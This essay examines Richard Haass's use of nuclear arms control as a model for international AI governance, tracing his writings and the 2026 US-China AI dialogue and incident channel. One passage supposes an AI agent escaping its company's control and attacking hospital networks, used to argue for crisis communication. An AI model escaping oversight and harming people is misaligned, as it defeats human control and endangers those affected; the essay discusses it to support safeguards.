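# Richard Haass on arms control as a model for governing artificial intelligence

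## Haass and arms control before AI, to 2022

Richard Haass (born 1951) is an American diplomat and foreign-policy writer. Since 2023, he has commented on artificial intelligence (AI) as a problem between states, using nuclear weapons and Cold War arms control as his guide. He held posts at the Defense Department and the State Department between 1979 and 1985. From February 2001 to June 2003, according to the Office of the Historian's *Richard Nathan Haass*, he was the State Department's director of policy planning, where he ran the secretary of state's in-house strategy staff. He then spent twenty years, until June 2023, as president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research and membership organization that publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He now writes a weekly newsletter, *Home & Away*. The Council's official biography, *Richard Haass*, also lists him as a consultant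 to Dataminr, Interos.ai and percipient.ai, three companies that sell AI-based analysis.

Whether arms control can serve as a model for AI depends a good deal on how the term is defined. It generally means agreed limits or rules on the numbers, types, testing, spread or use of weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who was later Haass's immediate predecessor in policy planning, gave the classic definition in 1961. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for, and Perkovich still used it in *No Losers* in 2024. On this definition, parties that neither trust nor like each other can still practice arms control if they share an interest in avoiding the worst.

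### The parts of Cold War arms control

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created a supranational body to control atomic energy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) describes it as arguably the first nuclear arms control proposal of the Cold War. It was also the most ambitious, but Moscow rejected it. The superpowers later agreed to piecemeal measures that limited the number of weapons, provided ways to check those limits, guarded against accidental war, and hindered the spread of the bomb.

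Most people picture arms control as numerical limits. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their ballistic missile launchers at roughly the levels they had already reached. They also accepted tight limits on missile defenses, reasoning that neither country would gain by striking first if it could not shield itself from retaliation. *Arms Control and Arms Race* says each government also had a competitive motive, wanting the most restraint on the other side and the least on its own.

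SALT I limited launchers, however, and because one missile can carry several warheads, both arsenals kept growing within the limits. Cuts came only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the later START agreements. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* credits them largely to Mikhail Gorbachev, who was by then ending the Cold War.

An arms limit does little good unless each party can verify that the other is keeping it. Under SALT I, each country verified compliance from a distance, chiefly with satellites, which can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a factory, so the INF Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, let each side send inspectors onto the other's territory, and each posted a permanent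 team outside one of the other's missile plants. The superpowers negotiated for a quarter of a century before they agreed to such inspections, and in the meantime they argued about cheating. Three White House reports alleged seven Soviet violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986, by the count in American Foreign Relations.

Confidence-building measures lower the risk that one side misreads the other, without limiting weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline." The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 applied the same idea to navies. The United States proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions and unsafe flybys between American and Soviet ships and planes. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval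 Institute, traced these incidents to the Soviet naval buildup. Moscow took more than two years to accept, but the agreement then needed only two rounds of talks, according to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists. The American navy secretary and the Soviet fleet's commander signed it at the Moscow summit.

Its provisions were modest and practical, and neither navy gave up any vessels. Each navy would generally give three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals would pass on information about incidents, and officials would meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol, also described by FAS, added a pledge not to simulate attacks on the other side's nonmilitary ships.

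Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a weapon from spreading to more states or groups. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, countries other than the five that had already tested a nuclear weapon promise never to acquire one, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material in civilian plants stays there. Nuclear technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for the core of a bomb. Inspection works as well as it does because nuclear material is scarce and hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh it.

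### The 1987 book

By the 1980s Americans were quarreling over whether arms control was worthwhile. *The Limits of Arm Control*, a 1983 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, dismissed as naive the widespread confidence that arms control would do much for nuclear stability. It also criticized Congress for tying support for the MX, a new American missile, to flexibility in negotiations, which in effect gave Moscow a veto over the weapon. The Harvard Crimson's *Blowing Up Arms Control* (1987) objected more mildly that arms control does nothing about the disputes that made the superpowers arm, such as the occupation of Afghanistan. Other critics feared "lulling," in which a treaty makes the public feel safe and Congress then stops paying for defense.

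*Superpower Arms Control: Setting the Record Straight* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) tested common claims of this sort about the effects of arms control against a set of historical cases. Haass edited the book with Albert Carnesale, a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the federal body then responsible for the subject. *Foreign Affairs* singled out the finding that agreements had not lulled the United States into spending less on defense. The evidence, its reviewer wrote, pointed to "quite the contrary."

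An arms control agency commissioned the work and had some stake in the answer, but the finding is plausible on other grounds. The Heritage paper complained that Congress would vote for the MX only while talks were under way. If so, negotiation was helping to fund the missile. Gottemoeller, drawing on her experience as a negotiator, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that countries sometimes have to build weapons before they can reduce them.

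The same finding is also a problem for supporters of arms control. Lowering military costs was one of the three purposes in Schelling and Halperin's definition, and agreements that left spending unchanged or raised it did not serve that purpose. Arms control can still be defended as a way of making a rivalry more predictable. That fits the Foreign Policy Research Institute's later judgment that the results were modest until the very end of the Cold War, though not insignificant.

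### Sovereign obligation and cyberspace

Thirty years later, in "World Order 2.0," the lead essay in Foreign Affairs' *Out of Order?* (2017), Haass addressed a different problem. Cold War arms control had two principal parties, each in control of its own weapons. Haass now argued that the old rules of international order were no longer enough because terrorists, diseases, emails and greenhouse gases can reach almost anywhere. Since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, order had rested on sovereignty, the right of states to be independent and run their own affairs. He wanted to keep that principle and add "sovereign obligation," under which a state also owes duties to other states for what happens inside its borders.

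Haass's idea of sovereign obligation concerns what a country owes to other countries. A government breaches it by letting terrorists train on its soil or by failing to report an epidemic. He distinguished it from the "responsibility to protect," a doctrine about what a government owes its own citizens, which in extreme cases can allow outside military intervention.

The essay uses nuclear weapons as an example of a norm, or expectation about acceptable conduct, that states broadly share but disagree about enforcing. Most governments oppose proliferation and accept limits on access to the relevant technology and material, but few support military action to stop it. Haass considered what other countries can do once a country has the bomb. They can live with it, as they have with Israel, India and Pakistan, though this weakens the norm. They can try diplomacy and sanctions, which often fail.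 They can strike when an attack looks imminent, if the intelligence is good enough, or strike earlier, which he thought would find little support and might make the world more violent. He recommended only that governments discuss the circumstances that might justify such a strike. He thought a formal agreement was unlikely, but that the discussion might make those circumstances less likely to arise.

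Cyberspace was harder still, since there the states had not yet agreed even on the norm. Haass sketched what a set of rules would ideally contain:

- a single, integrated global network, with limits on what governments may do to block the flow of information;
- a ban on commercial espionage and the theft of intellectual property;
- limits on disruptive activity in peacetime, with exceptions for cyberattacks that frustrate proliferation or terrorism;
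- eventually, an annex to the laws of war that specifies which cyber operations are permissible;
- a duty on each government to stop and punish anyone who carries out prohibited acts from its territory.

These rules would govern conduct rather than count or cap anything. Haass named no method of verification, although it is often difficult to establish who carried out a cyberattack. The exceptions are also a weakness, because a government that breaks into a foreign network can nearly always say it was looking for terrorists or a weapons program, and the essay names no one to judge the claim. Haass wrote that even limited consensus would take "enormous effort," and that the sensible aim for the time being was to start drafting a code of conduct while the problems were still fairly new.

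A few weeks later, Haass (2017) was blunter in *How to Guard Against Cyber Hacks*. He wrote that the open and secure internet Washington had endorsed in 2011 was a long way off, and warned that resistance to global rules might come from the United States as well as from Russia and China. In the meantime, he argued, the United States would have to deter attacks, reduce its vulnerability and become more resilient.

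Haass proposed extensive consultations. In the Foreign Affairs essay, he argued that many issues are not ripe for negotiation, but that consultations can meanwhile clarify what each side considers acceptable and the consequences of going further. He wanted the major powers to begin with bilateral and informal meetings and thought it too early to use the G-20 or the UN Security Council. He also argued that the United States would have to bind itself. It had criticized China for ignoring the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States had never ratified.

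One objection to sovereign obligation is that the states whose consent it most needs have the least reason to agree. Anna Nadibaidze, writing on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council, thought Moscow unlikely to support the idea unless Washington showed that it would deal with Russia on equal terms. Haass had already conceded much of this. He expected the idea to need years or even decades, and he saw relations among the major powers getting worse as the talks began.

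### From Moscow to Beijing

In September 2020 a listener at the UCLA Burkle Center asked Haass what the Soviet-American rivalry could teach the United States about China. His answer is the clearest statement of how he understood the Cold War before he began discussing AI. He said the superpowers had done few positive things together but had practiced "negative cooperation," agreeing not to do certain things. His examples were the arms control treaties, which provided for inspection and verification, and the unwritten rules against directly attacking each other or each other's close allies.

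He thought some of this still useful. Six years before his 2026 call for regular US-China talks, he wanted a strategic dialogue with China to work out "rules of the road" that would keep competition within bounds and leave room for limited cooperation. He hoped the next administration would begin it in private. He saw more to gain from it than there had ever been with Moscow, because China was far more integrated into the world economy. That integration also meant, in his view, that the two countries would have to cut some economic ties. Ordinary trade in farm goods could continue, but some exchanges of technology would have to stop for reasons of security, privacy or competition.

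Haass also told the audience that Microsoft, Apple and Google mattered more internationally than all but a handful of the UN's member states, and that international arrangements should make room for such companies. Companies had no comparable role in Cold War arms control. Defense contractors built the missiles, but governments owned them and could agree by treaty to give them up.

None of these writings was about AI, so their implications for AI are inferences. A reader of only these writings would probably expect Haass to favor early talks with China over a treaty, seek rules on use before limits on capability, want companies included in the talks, and urge the United States to strengthen its own defenses in the meantime. There is less evidence of what he would propose for verification. He counted inspection among the nuclear rivals' achievements but proposed nothing like it for cyberspace,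 and an AI model seems more like a cyber weapon than a missile because it is software and can be copied.

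## AI enters his commentary, 2023 to 2025: the nuclear comparison and its limits

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were common in 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a letter in which leading machine-learning scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the US agency that regulates nuclear plants. Haass was closer to Guterres and Altman than to Musk and the scientists, because he was interested in what sort of arrangement could contain the danger rather than in how it compared with others.

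### Haass's remarks in order

Haass made the comparison most directly in the spring of 2023, shortly before he left the presidency of the Council on Foreign Relations, at a Council event for members and their children. According to the transcript, *Daughters and Sons Guest Event*, the moderator asked what worried him most about the world. He talked about geopolitics, then global problems such as climate change, and then new technologies, which he called "almost a third sphere." He wanted to exploit the benign uses of AI and rein in the malign ones, and he worried because it was all happening so fast. He said the task was to build a "regime," meaning a global arrangement. "We did it, in some ways, sixty, fifty years ago with nuclear weapons," he said, but he called AI "a much more difficult challenge."

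The hotline, the Nonproliferation Treaty and SALT I all date from fifty to sixty years before 2023. The Nonproliferation Treaty is the closest match for what Haass described, because it too promoted a technology as well as restricting it, by promising access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

In the same answer Haass ridiculed the idea of a six-month pause in AI development, comparing it to calling a time-out in basketball and expecting the other side not to score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, had proposed such a pause in an open letter that March. Haass's objection is a good one against a country or company that stops alone, but it is weaker against the letter's proposal, a verifiable pause that included all the key developers. Cold War negotiators had faced the same objection and agreed to stop only where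 each side could see that the other had stopped too, but Haass did not say how anyone could see that with AI.

His other appearances that year dealt more with technology and China than with AI. In June, in *The Future of U.S. Foreign Policy, With Richard Haass*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview marking his departure, he said he was not against Chinese growth but might object to China's taking "certain things" and using them for military purposes. In September he published *The New World Disorder*, a Project Syndicate column about a UN General Assembly that Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi had skipped. The summary above the column lists "the AI arms race" among the reasons for gloom, but editors usually write such summaries, so the phrase may not be his.

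On October 2 he told the Economic Club of New York (2023) that American economic policy toward China confused him. The Treasury secretary spoke of a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but he said "the small yard at times looks pretty big." He could not tell whether Washington wanted to keep certain technologies from China's military and intelligence services or to slow China's economy as a whole. AI did not come up in either the June or the October interview.

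In his year-end column, *A Year of War and Little Peace*, Haass (2023) wrote that AI had had a breakthrough year and that governments had taken "some hesitant steps at regulation." But the technology was moving faster than they could grasp, and policymakers were wary of closing off useful applications. He concluded that the world was more likely to be affected by AI than to affect its development. This was much gloomier than his spring remark, which had treated a regime as difficult but worth building.

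In July 2024, on the Travelers Institute webinar *Geopolitical Risks and Global Hot Spots* (2024), he predicted that heavy state-directed investment would make China competitive in AI and quantum computing despite its other troubles. He also said that the United States did not want certain technologies to reach China. In October 2025, on *US Foreign Policy* (2025), an episode of Frazer Rice's podcast, he said that AI would take white-collar as well as blue-collar jobs, that the country had no safety net for people who never find a first job, and that the issue would feature in the 2028 elections. He did not mention arms control in that exchange.

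In these remarks, Haass takes from the nuclear age the aim of an international arrangement that restrains a technology without giving up its benefits, and evidence that rivals can avoid the worst. He told the Economic Club that people once thought conflict with the Soviet Union was inevitable, but the Cold War never became a direct war between the two sides.

The nuclear comparison is limited partly because the rival is different. At the spring 2023 event, Haass again brought up China's place in the world economy, and said that because of it Cold War metaphors "don't work very well" and "the old handbook won't work." Nuclear arms control was also in trouble. In 2024 he worried that existing nuclear treaties would expire in 2026 and that a new arms race might follow.

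In these remarks, Haass gave only one reason, speed, why a regime for AI would be so much harder to build than one for nuclear weapons. At least four other differences matter, and he touched on some of them while discussing other topics.

### Verification

Haass did not discuss how one country might check another's AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which considers arms control's warnings for AI, begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to ban all tests, but Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. The inspections mattered because seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That summer the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground, limiting the agreement to what each could check from outside.

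Missile silos are easy to count in satellite photographs because they are large, take months to dig, stay in place and have only one use. Analysts can then estimate how many missiles the silos could hold.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The figure is realistic, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023, now revoked, used it as a reporting threshold. A leading chip of that year performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. One chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to reach the limit. A developer with 29,000 chips could reach it in 100 days.

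That many chips need a large building and tens of megawatts of power. A satellite can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but the pictures will not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also will not show whether a training run stopped just short of the limit or went on to double it, or whether the developer split the run between two sites.

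Inspectors inside the building, with access to the operator's records, might be able to tell. But even with perfect inspection, this limit would miss a great deal, because it counts the operations used in training, and better algorithms can produce a stronger model with the same number. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed for a given result to a quarter. A developer that had used 8 × 10^25 operations could then match its old model with 2 × 10^25, or use the same 8 × 10^25 to train a much better one. Both governments could comply with the agreement's terms while their developers kept building stronger models. SALT I had a similar flaw, since it counted launchers while the superpowers added warheads.

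Negotiators could lower the limit to 10^25 operations, but 2,900 chips could then reach it in 100 days, and a site of that size is much easier to hide or pass off as ordinary commercial computing. Better algorithms would then force them to lower the limit again. Training a leading model still takes a great many chips, so each government would benefit from knowing how many the other has. This would help it judge how fast its rival could move, much as advance notice does between navies, but it would not limit what anyone's models can do.

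### Private companies

Haass argued in 2020 that international arrangements should make room for the big technology companies, and he has since returned to the subject of their power. He hosts the podcast Alternate Shots with John Ellis. According to the published description of their 2026 episode *Pope Leo, AI, and the Knicks*, the two discuss a backlash against Silicon Valley's concentration of power, and Haass argues that the debate over AI is becoming a debate about governance itself.

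A treaty binds governments, which was enough for weapons that governments owned. An AI company trains its own models, keeps them on computers it owns or rents, and decides when to sell them, so a government that signs an AI treaty has to pass a domestic law before the treaty has much effect. Until then, much depends on the company's own judgment. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. Gordon Goldstein describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), and adds that the company was urging its rivals to accept a form of arms control. No missile contractor of the 1970s was in a position to withhold a weapon or urge its rivals to accept such limits.

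One response is to let companies make their own commitments, which is roughly what Anthropic was asking its rivals to do. Goldstein thought the effort might be imperative but would be difficult.

Haass's wish to include companies makes sense, because a promise about AI means little without the firms that build it. But no company can inspect another or make it keep its word, and any company that stays out can sell what the others hold back. If American companies signed an agreement without their government, it would be somewhat like Lockheed joining SALT I without the United States. Companies can take part in the talks, but governments would still have to enforce any agreement.

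### Diffusion

Haass came closest to describing this difference in the 2024 webinar, though he was not talking about AI. Asked how diplomacy had changed since 2000, he said it had become harder, partly because there was "far more military and communications technology in many more hands."

Nuclear nonproliferation relies on inspectors monitoring scarce material. Training a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at the time) has a similar bottleneck, because few organizations can assemble the chips. That bottleneck disappears when a developer releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can alter them.

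AI also spreads into the leading country from abroad. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he called fast and cheap.

Nuclear nonproliferation policy tries to reduce the number of suppliers, but a government that dislikes its companies' dependence on Chinese models has a reason to want more American open-weight models, which would increase that number. Atoms for Peace, the program under which the United States exported research reactors from the 1950s on, in part to win friends, is a partial Cold War precedent. The comparison is limited because those reactors came with inspections, and a downloaded model comes with a license agreement instead.

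None of this rules out controls on the most capable models while a few companies still keep them on their own servers. But any such control would work only for a time, and how long depends on how far behind the open-weight developers are.

### Dual use

Haass was more explicit about dual use, saying in the spring of 2023 that all technologies have "benign and malign applications." In his December column, he gave the fear of losing the benign applications as one reason governments had regulated so little.

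Inspectors can distinguish civilian from military uranium by measuring its enrichment, which is usually between 3 and 5 percent for reactor fuel and around 90 percent for bomb material. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model, because the same parameters on the same chips serve both purposes and only the request differs. With Mythos Preview, for example, the people who run networks can use a list of ten thousand vulnerabilities to plan repairs, but attackers can use the same list to choose targets.

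Haass was willing to keep certain technologies from China's military but did not want to hold back its economy. That distinction is hard to apply to advanced chips, which can help design a weapon or run a hospital's software, because an export control stops both uses. Washington may sincerely intend to stop only the military use, but Beijing can observe only that the chips have not arrived. By July 2024 Haass was telling business listeners that the restrictions had become broader and stricter, and he advised companies to consider carefully how much they depended on China. He did not explain how the restrictions could be narrowed.

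Because AI has both civilian and military uses, rules about conduct are also more suitable than rules about possession. Haass had moved in this direction on cyberspace in 2017. Governments can agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, for example, even if they don't agree on who may own it.

### For and against an AI version of arms control

Specialists disagree about whether experience with nuclear arms control can help in governing AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes one camp that finds the analogy constructive and another that considers it an irrelevant distraction.

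The best-known case for using arms control as a model for governing AI appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on October 13, 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) asked whether AI might let small groups make viruses as deadly as anything a great power could once produce, and whether it might erode nuclear deterrence. If so, Washington and Beijing both stand to lose, and neither can solve the problem alone. Kissinger had made his name at the Council in the 1950s with a book on nuclear weapons. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had popularized the "Thucydides trap," the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Haass had dismissed that idea eleven days earlier at the Economic Club, calling talk of an inevitable US-China collision "poppycock," but his views on what to do about AI were not far from theirs.

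*The Path to AI Arms Control* cites the long period without nuclear war as evidence that rivals can cooperate. In 1945, it says, no one could imagine the world going seven decades without another nuclear attack. From this it concludes that America and China must work together.

Their critics can reply that fear of retaliation may have kept the peace more than any agreement did. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, while an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic might never be traced to its author. The record therefore supports restraint in using a weapon more than limits on building it, and with AI even restraint in use would be harder to police. This is a serious objection to a treaty with caps, but a weaker one to the claim that the two governments should cooperate against third parties both have reason to stop, such as terrorists trying to make a virus.

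Dodge and Hochberg took the opposite side in July 2026 and called AI arms control a disastrous mistake. They start from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and that no country will remain a great power without its own advanced AI. If so, a country that obeys a limit while its rival evades it could lose its position in the world. The risk is greater because compliance is hard to verify, so the country might not discover the evasion until too late. The 1987 study found that treaties had not lulled Americans into spending less, but this is only partly reassuring because satellites could check those treaties' main terms.

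Their argument is persuasive against numerical limits that nobody can verify. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US-China AI policy at the White House, also thought an agreement "extremely unlikely today," in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, he wanted Washington to take steps that would make one more likely later. Arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense also includes much besides limits. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down but argue that the two governments still have plenty to discuss. Such talks don't require inspectors, and neither side has to give up a model to take part.

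Haass's 2023 remarks partly reflect both positions. His time-out joke expresses the same fear as Dodge and Hochberg's argument, that the other side will keep going, while his call for a regime aligns him with Kissinger and Allison. That fear is compatible with a regime that either binds China as firmly as the United States or begins with measures that require neither country to stop. Haass had not yet said which he had in mind.

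## The case for regular US-China talks, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Haass told the annual Caixin Summit in Hong Kong by video that the US-China relationship "needs to be institutionalised and regularised in its diplomatic interactions." He said meetings between senior officials should be routine enough to stop being news. Nurmamat (2026) reported in *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era* that Haass also wanted closer cooperation on technologies such as AI, and more transparency to keep relations from getting worse.

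Caixin, the host, published its own account as *理查德·哈斯：中美合作应多于竞争* (2026), whose headline means that China and the United States should cooperate more than they compete. In the more cautious summary beneath it, Haass wants the two countries to accept and manage their competition while looking for more cooperation. Even this is more hopeful than the "negative cooperation" he had seen between Washington and Moscow.

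Caixin also noted that President Trump's trip to Beijing that May was the fourteenth visit to China by an American president since 1972, or roughly one every four years. Visits this rare are bound to be news, and both leaders need to show results from them.

Before Trump's trip, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York policy group, had called for more regular contact, much as Haass did. NCAFP (2026) worried that both governments kept adding legal and regulatory measures to use against each other, and that each might misjudge which of them was in the stronger position. It wanted new channels for economic and security matters, including one like the channel between Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

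### How regular meetings could lower the risk

The United States and China have reason to hold such meetings even if they do not trust each other. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes the control of an American company and starts breaking into hospital networks in Guangdong. Officials in Beijing trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia, but they cannot tell whether it is an American attack, a crime or an accident. If they assume it is an attack and retaliate, officials in Washington, who may know nothing about the hospitals, will see an unprovoked attack on American networks.

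If Washington only told Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, it would not help much, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. But Washington could include details that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the server addresses and stolen passwords the agent is using. Chinese technicians could use these details to shut the agent out. Beijing could believe this warning without trusting Washington, because a real attacker who sent it would ruin their own attack.

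A hypothetical example shows how much the warning could matter. Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack. It expects Washington to send a detailed warning nine times in ten after an accident, but only one time in ten after an attack it had ordered. Receiving the warning would lower the chance that the intrusion was deliberate to about 3 percent (0.02 divided by 0.74), while receiving none would raise it to about 69 percent (0.18 divided by 0.26).

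Washington can warn Beijing only about AI accidents it knows of, and it will often have to learn of them from the company involved. If the company doesn't report an accident, Washington won't use the channel that was meant to reassure Beijing, and its silence will look like guilt. An incident channel between governments therefore works properly only if each government also requires its own developers to report incidents quickly.

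An emergency line could carry the warning, but regular meetings would make it more useful. Officials could agree in advance on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. After an incident, they could review it together, as American and Soviet naval officers did every year under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Beijing would learn over time whether American warnings had been accurate, and it has no other good way to reach an estimate like nine in ten.

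Regular meetings also make it easier to ask for help. When meetings are rare, the government that requests one looks worried or weak, but neither side has to request a meeting that is already scheduled. As the September summit ended, Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing should start meeting regularly before such a crisis happens.

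Meetings of this kind deal with accidents and misreadings, but they do not slow AI development and would not stop a government that wanted to attack. Whether such talks are enough depends on how much of the danger from AI comes from governments misunderstanding each other and how much comes from the models themselves.

### Talking to adversaries

Haass had defended talks with a much more hostile government three years earlier. In April 2023, in the second year of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, he and several other former American officials met a group of Russian diplomats led by Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov. NBC News reported the meeting that July, and critics attacked Haass personally. Haass (2023) replied in *Jaw to Jaw* that such meetings keep channels open when official contact has broken down and the stakes are high. He argued that participants can speak more candidly and try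 out ideas because they represent only themselves, though they keep their government informed. He called the meetings "conversations, not negotiations," and said that agreeing to meet implied no sympathy for the other side's views.

He also wrote that diplomacy is "not a favor granted to another side but a tool," to be weighed against other tools. In the same newsletter he supported large-scale, sustained military aid to Ukraine, which he saw as compatible with talking to Russia.

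The newsletter contains a good example of what private messages can do. Haass cited a Financial Times report that China had pressed Vladimir Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The report also said that the United States, Britain and France had told Moscow they would respond to nuclear use by entering the war and destroying Russian forces in Ukraine. These governments did not have to trust Moscow to send the message, which was useful because Moscow would know the consequences before it acted.

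The Lavrov meeting was unofficial and confidential, and Haass thought it worked better that way, but in 2026 he wanted official US-China meetings and more transparency. The two positions are compatible if transparency means telling the other government more, which does not require telling the public. The reaction to the NBC story also shows why he might want meetings to stop being news, because officials who expect a scandal each time they meet a rival will meet less often.

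### Taiwan and the price of a summit

Two weeks after the Caixin Summit, Haass (2026) argued in *Strait is the Gate* that Washington should approve a paused arms sale to Taiwan, even if Xi Jinping cancelled his September visit in response. The piece summarized a *Foreign Affairs* article he had written with David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. They argued that Xi wants Taiwan without a war and has decided that Trump is his surest way to get it. Haass saw Xi's influence in Trump's actions after the May summit, when Trump used Beijing's language about Taiwanese politics and paused the sale. Haass thought losing the visit would be "a price well worth paying" if Xi came away understanding that Taiwan was not his for the taking.

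The dispute over Taiwan also affects AI, though Haass was not discussing AI here. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Haass also thought the threat of losing advanced technology helped deter an invasion, because he expected the United States and its allies to respond by cutting off China's access and imposing heavy sanctions.

Haass's position on Taiwan is at odds with his call for regular talks, though less than it first appears. He was willing to give up one visit, but nothing in the newsletter suggests he would give up diplomacy with China. He also had a reason to worry about concessions tied to summits, because he thought Trump might have concluded that better trade or a broader détente justified weaker support for Taiwan. A president who badly wants a successful summit can be pressed into concessions to get it. If the two governments met every month, no single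 meeting would matter much, and a threat to cancel one would carry less weight.

Regular talks work only if both governments keep them separate from their other disputes. In May 1972 President Nixon mined Haiphong harbor in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow two weeks later and signed SALT I. China has been less willing to separate the two. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. If Washington followed Haass's advice on Taiwan, Beijing might well suspend the AI talks as well as the summit.

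The best answer is for both governments to agree to keep the emergency channel open whatever happens to the meetings. Beijing would have a reason to accept this, since closing the channel would also cut off warnings about American accidents that affect China.

### What the summits produced on AI

The two leaders first discussed AI in Beijing in May. A few days after Trump left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing did not say what the dialogue would cover. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors," such as terrorists and criminals, while Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on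 safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

Bessent wanted a form of nonproliferation, which suits rivals because neither has to limit its own models. Xie's remarks allowed for a wider discussion of how developers in both countries make their models safe.

By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before they met in Washington. Officials did much of the work before Xi arrived. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. According to Kelly and colleagues, US officials also announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. This supports Haass's preference for routine contact between officials,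 because they seem to have settled the main result before the summit.

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). They did not agree on any limits for AI models or chips. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, he and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

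Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Prescott (2026) argued in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit may go down in history as a fatal blunder in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized." Haass had asked for almost exactly that in June, so by his standard the summit was a modest success. But it did little to address the concerns of anyone who thinks the models themselves are the main danger.

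Competition explains much of the caution. Shortly before the summit, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Haass had expressed the same worry in his time-out joke in 2023. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

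The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the state dinner for Xi. Haass had long wanted such companies included, but attending a dinner gives them no duties. They would have a real role in the incident channel, because they are likely to be the first to know when something has gone wrong.

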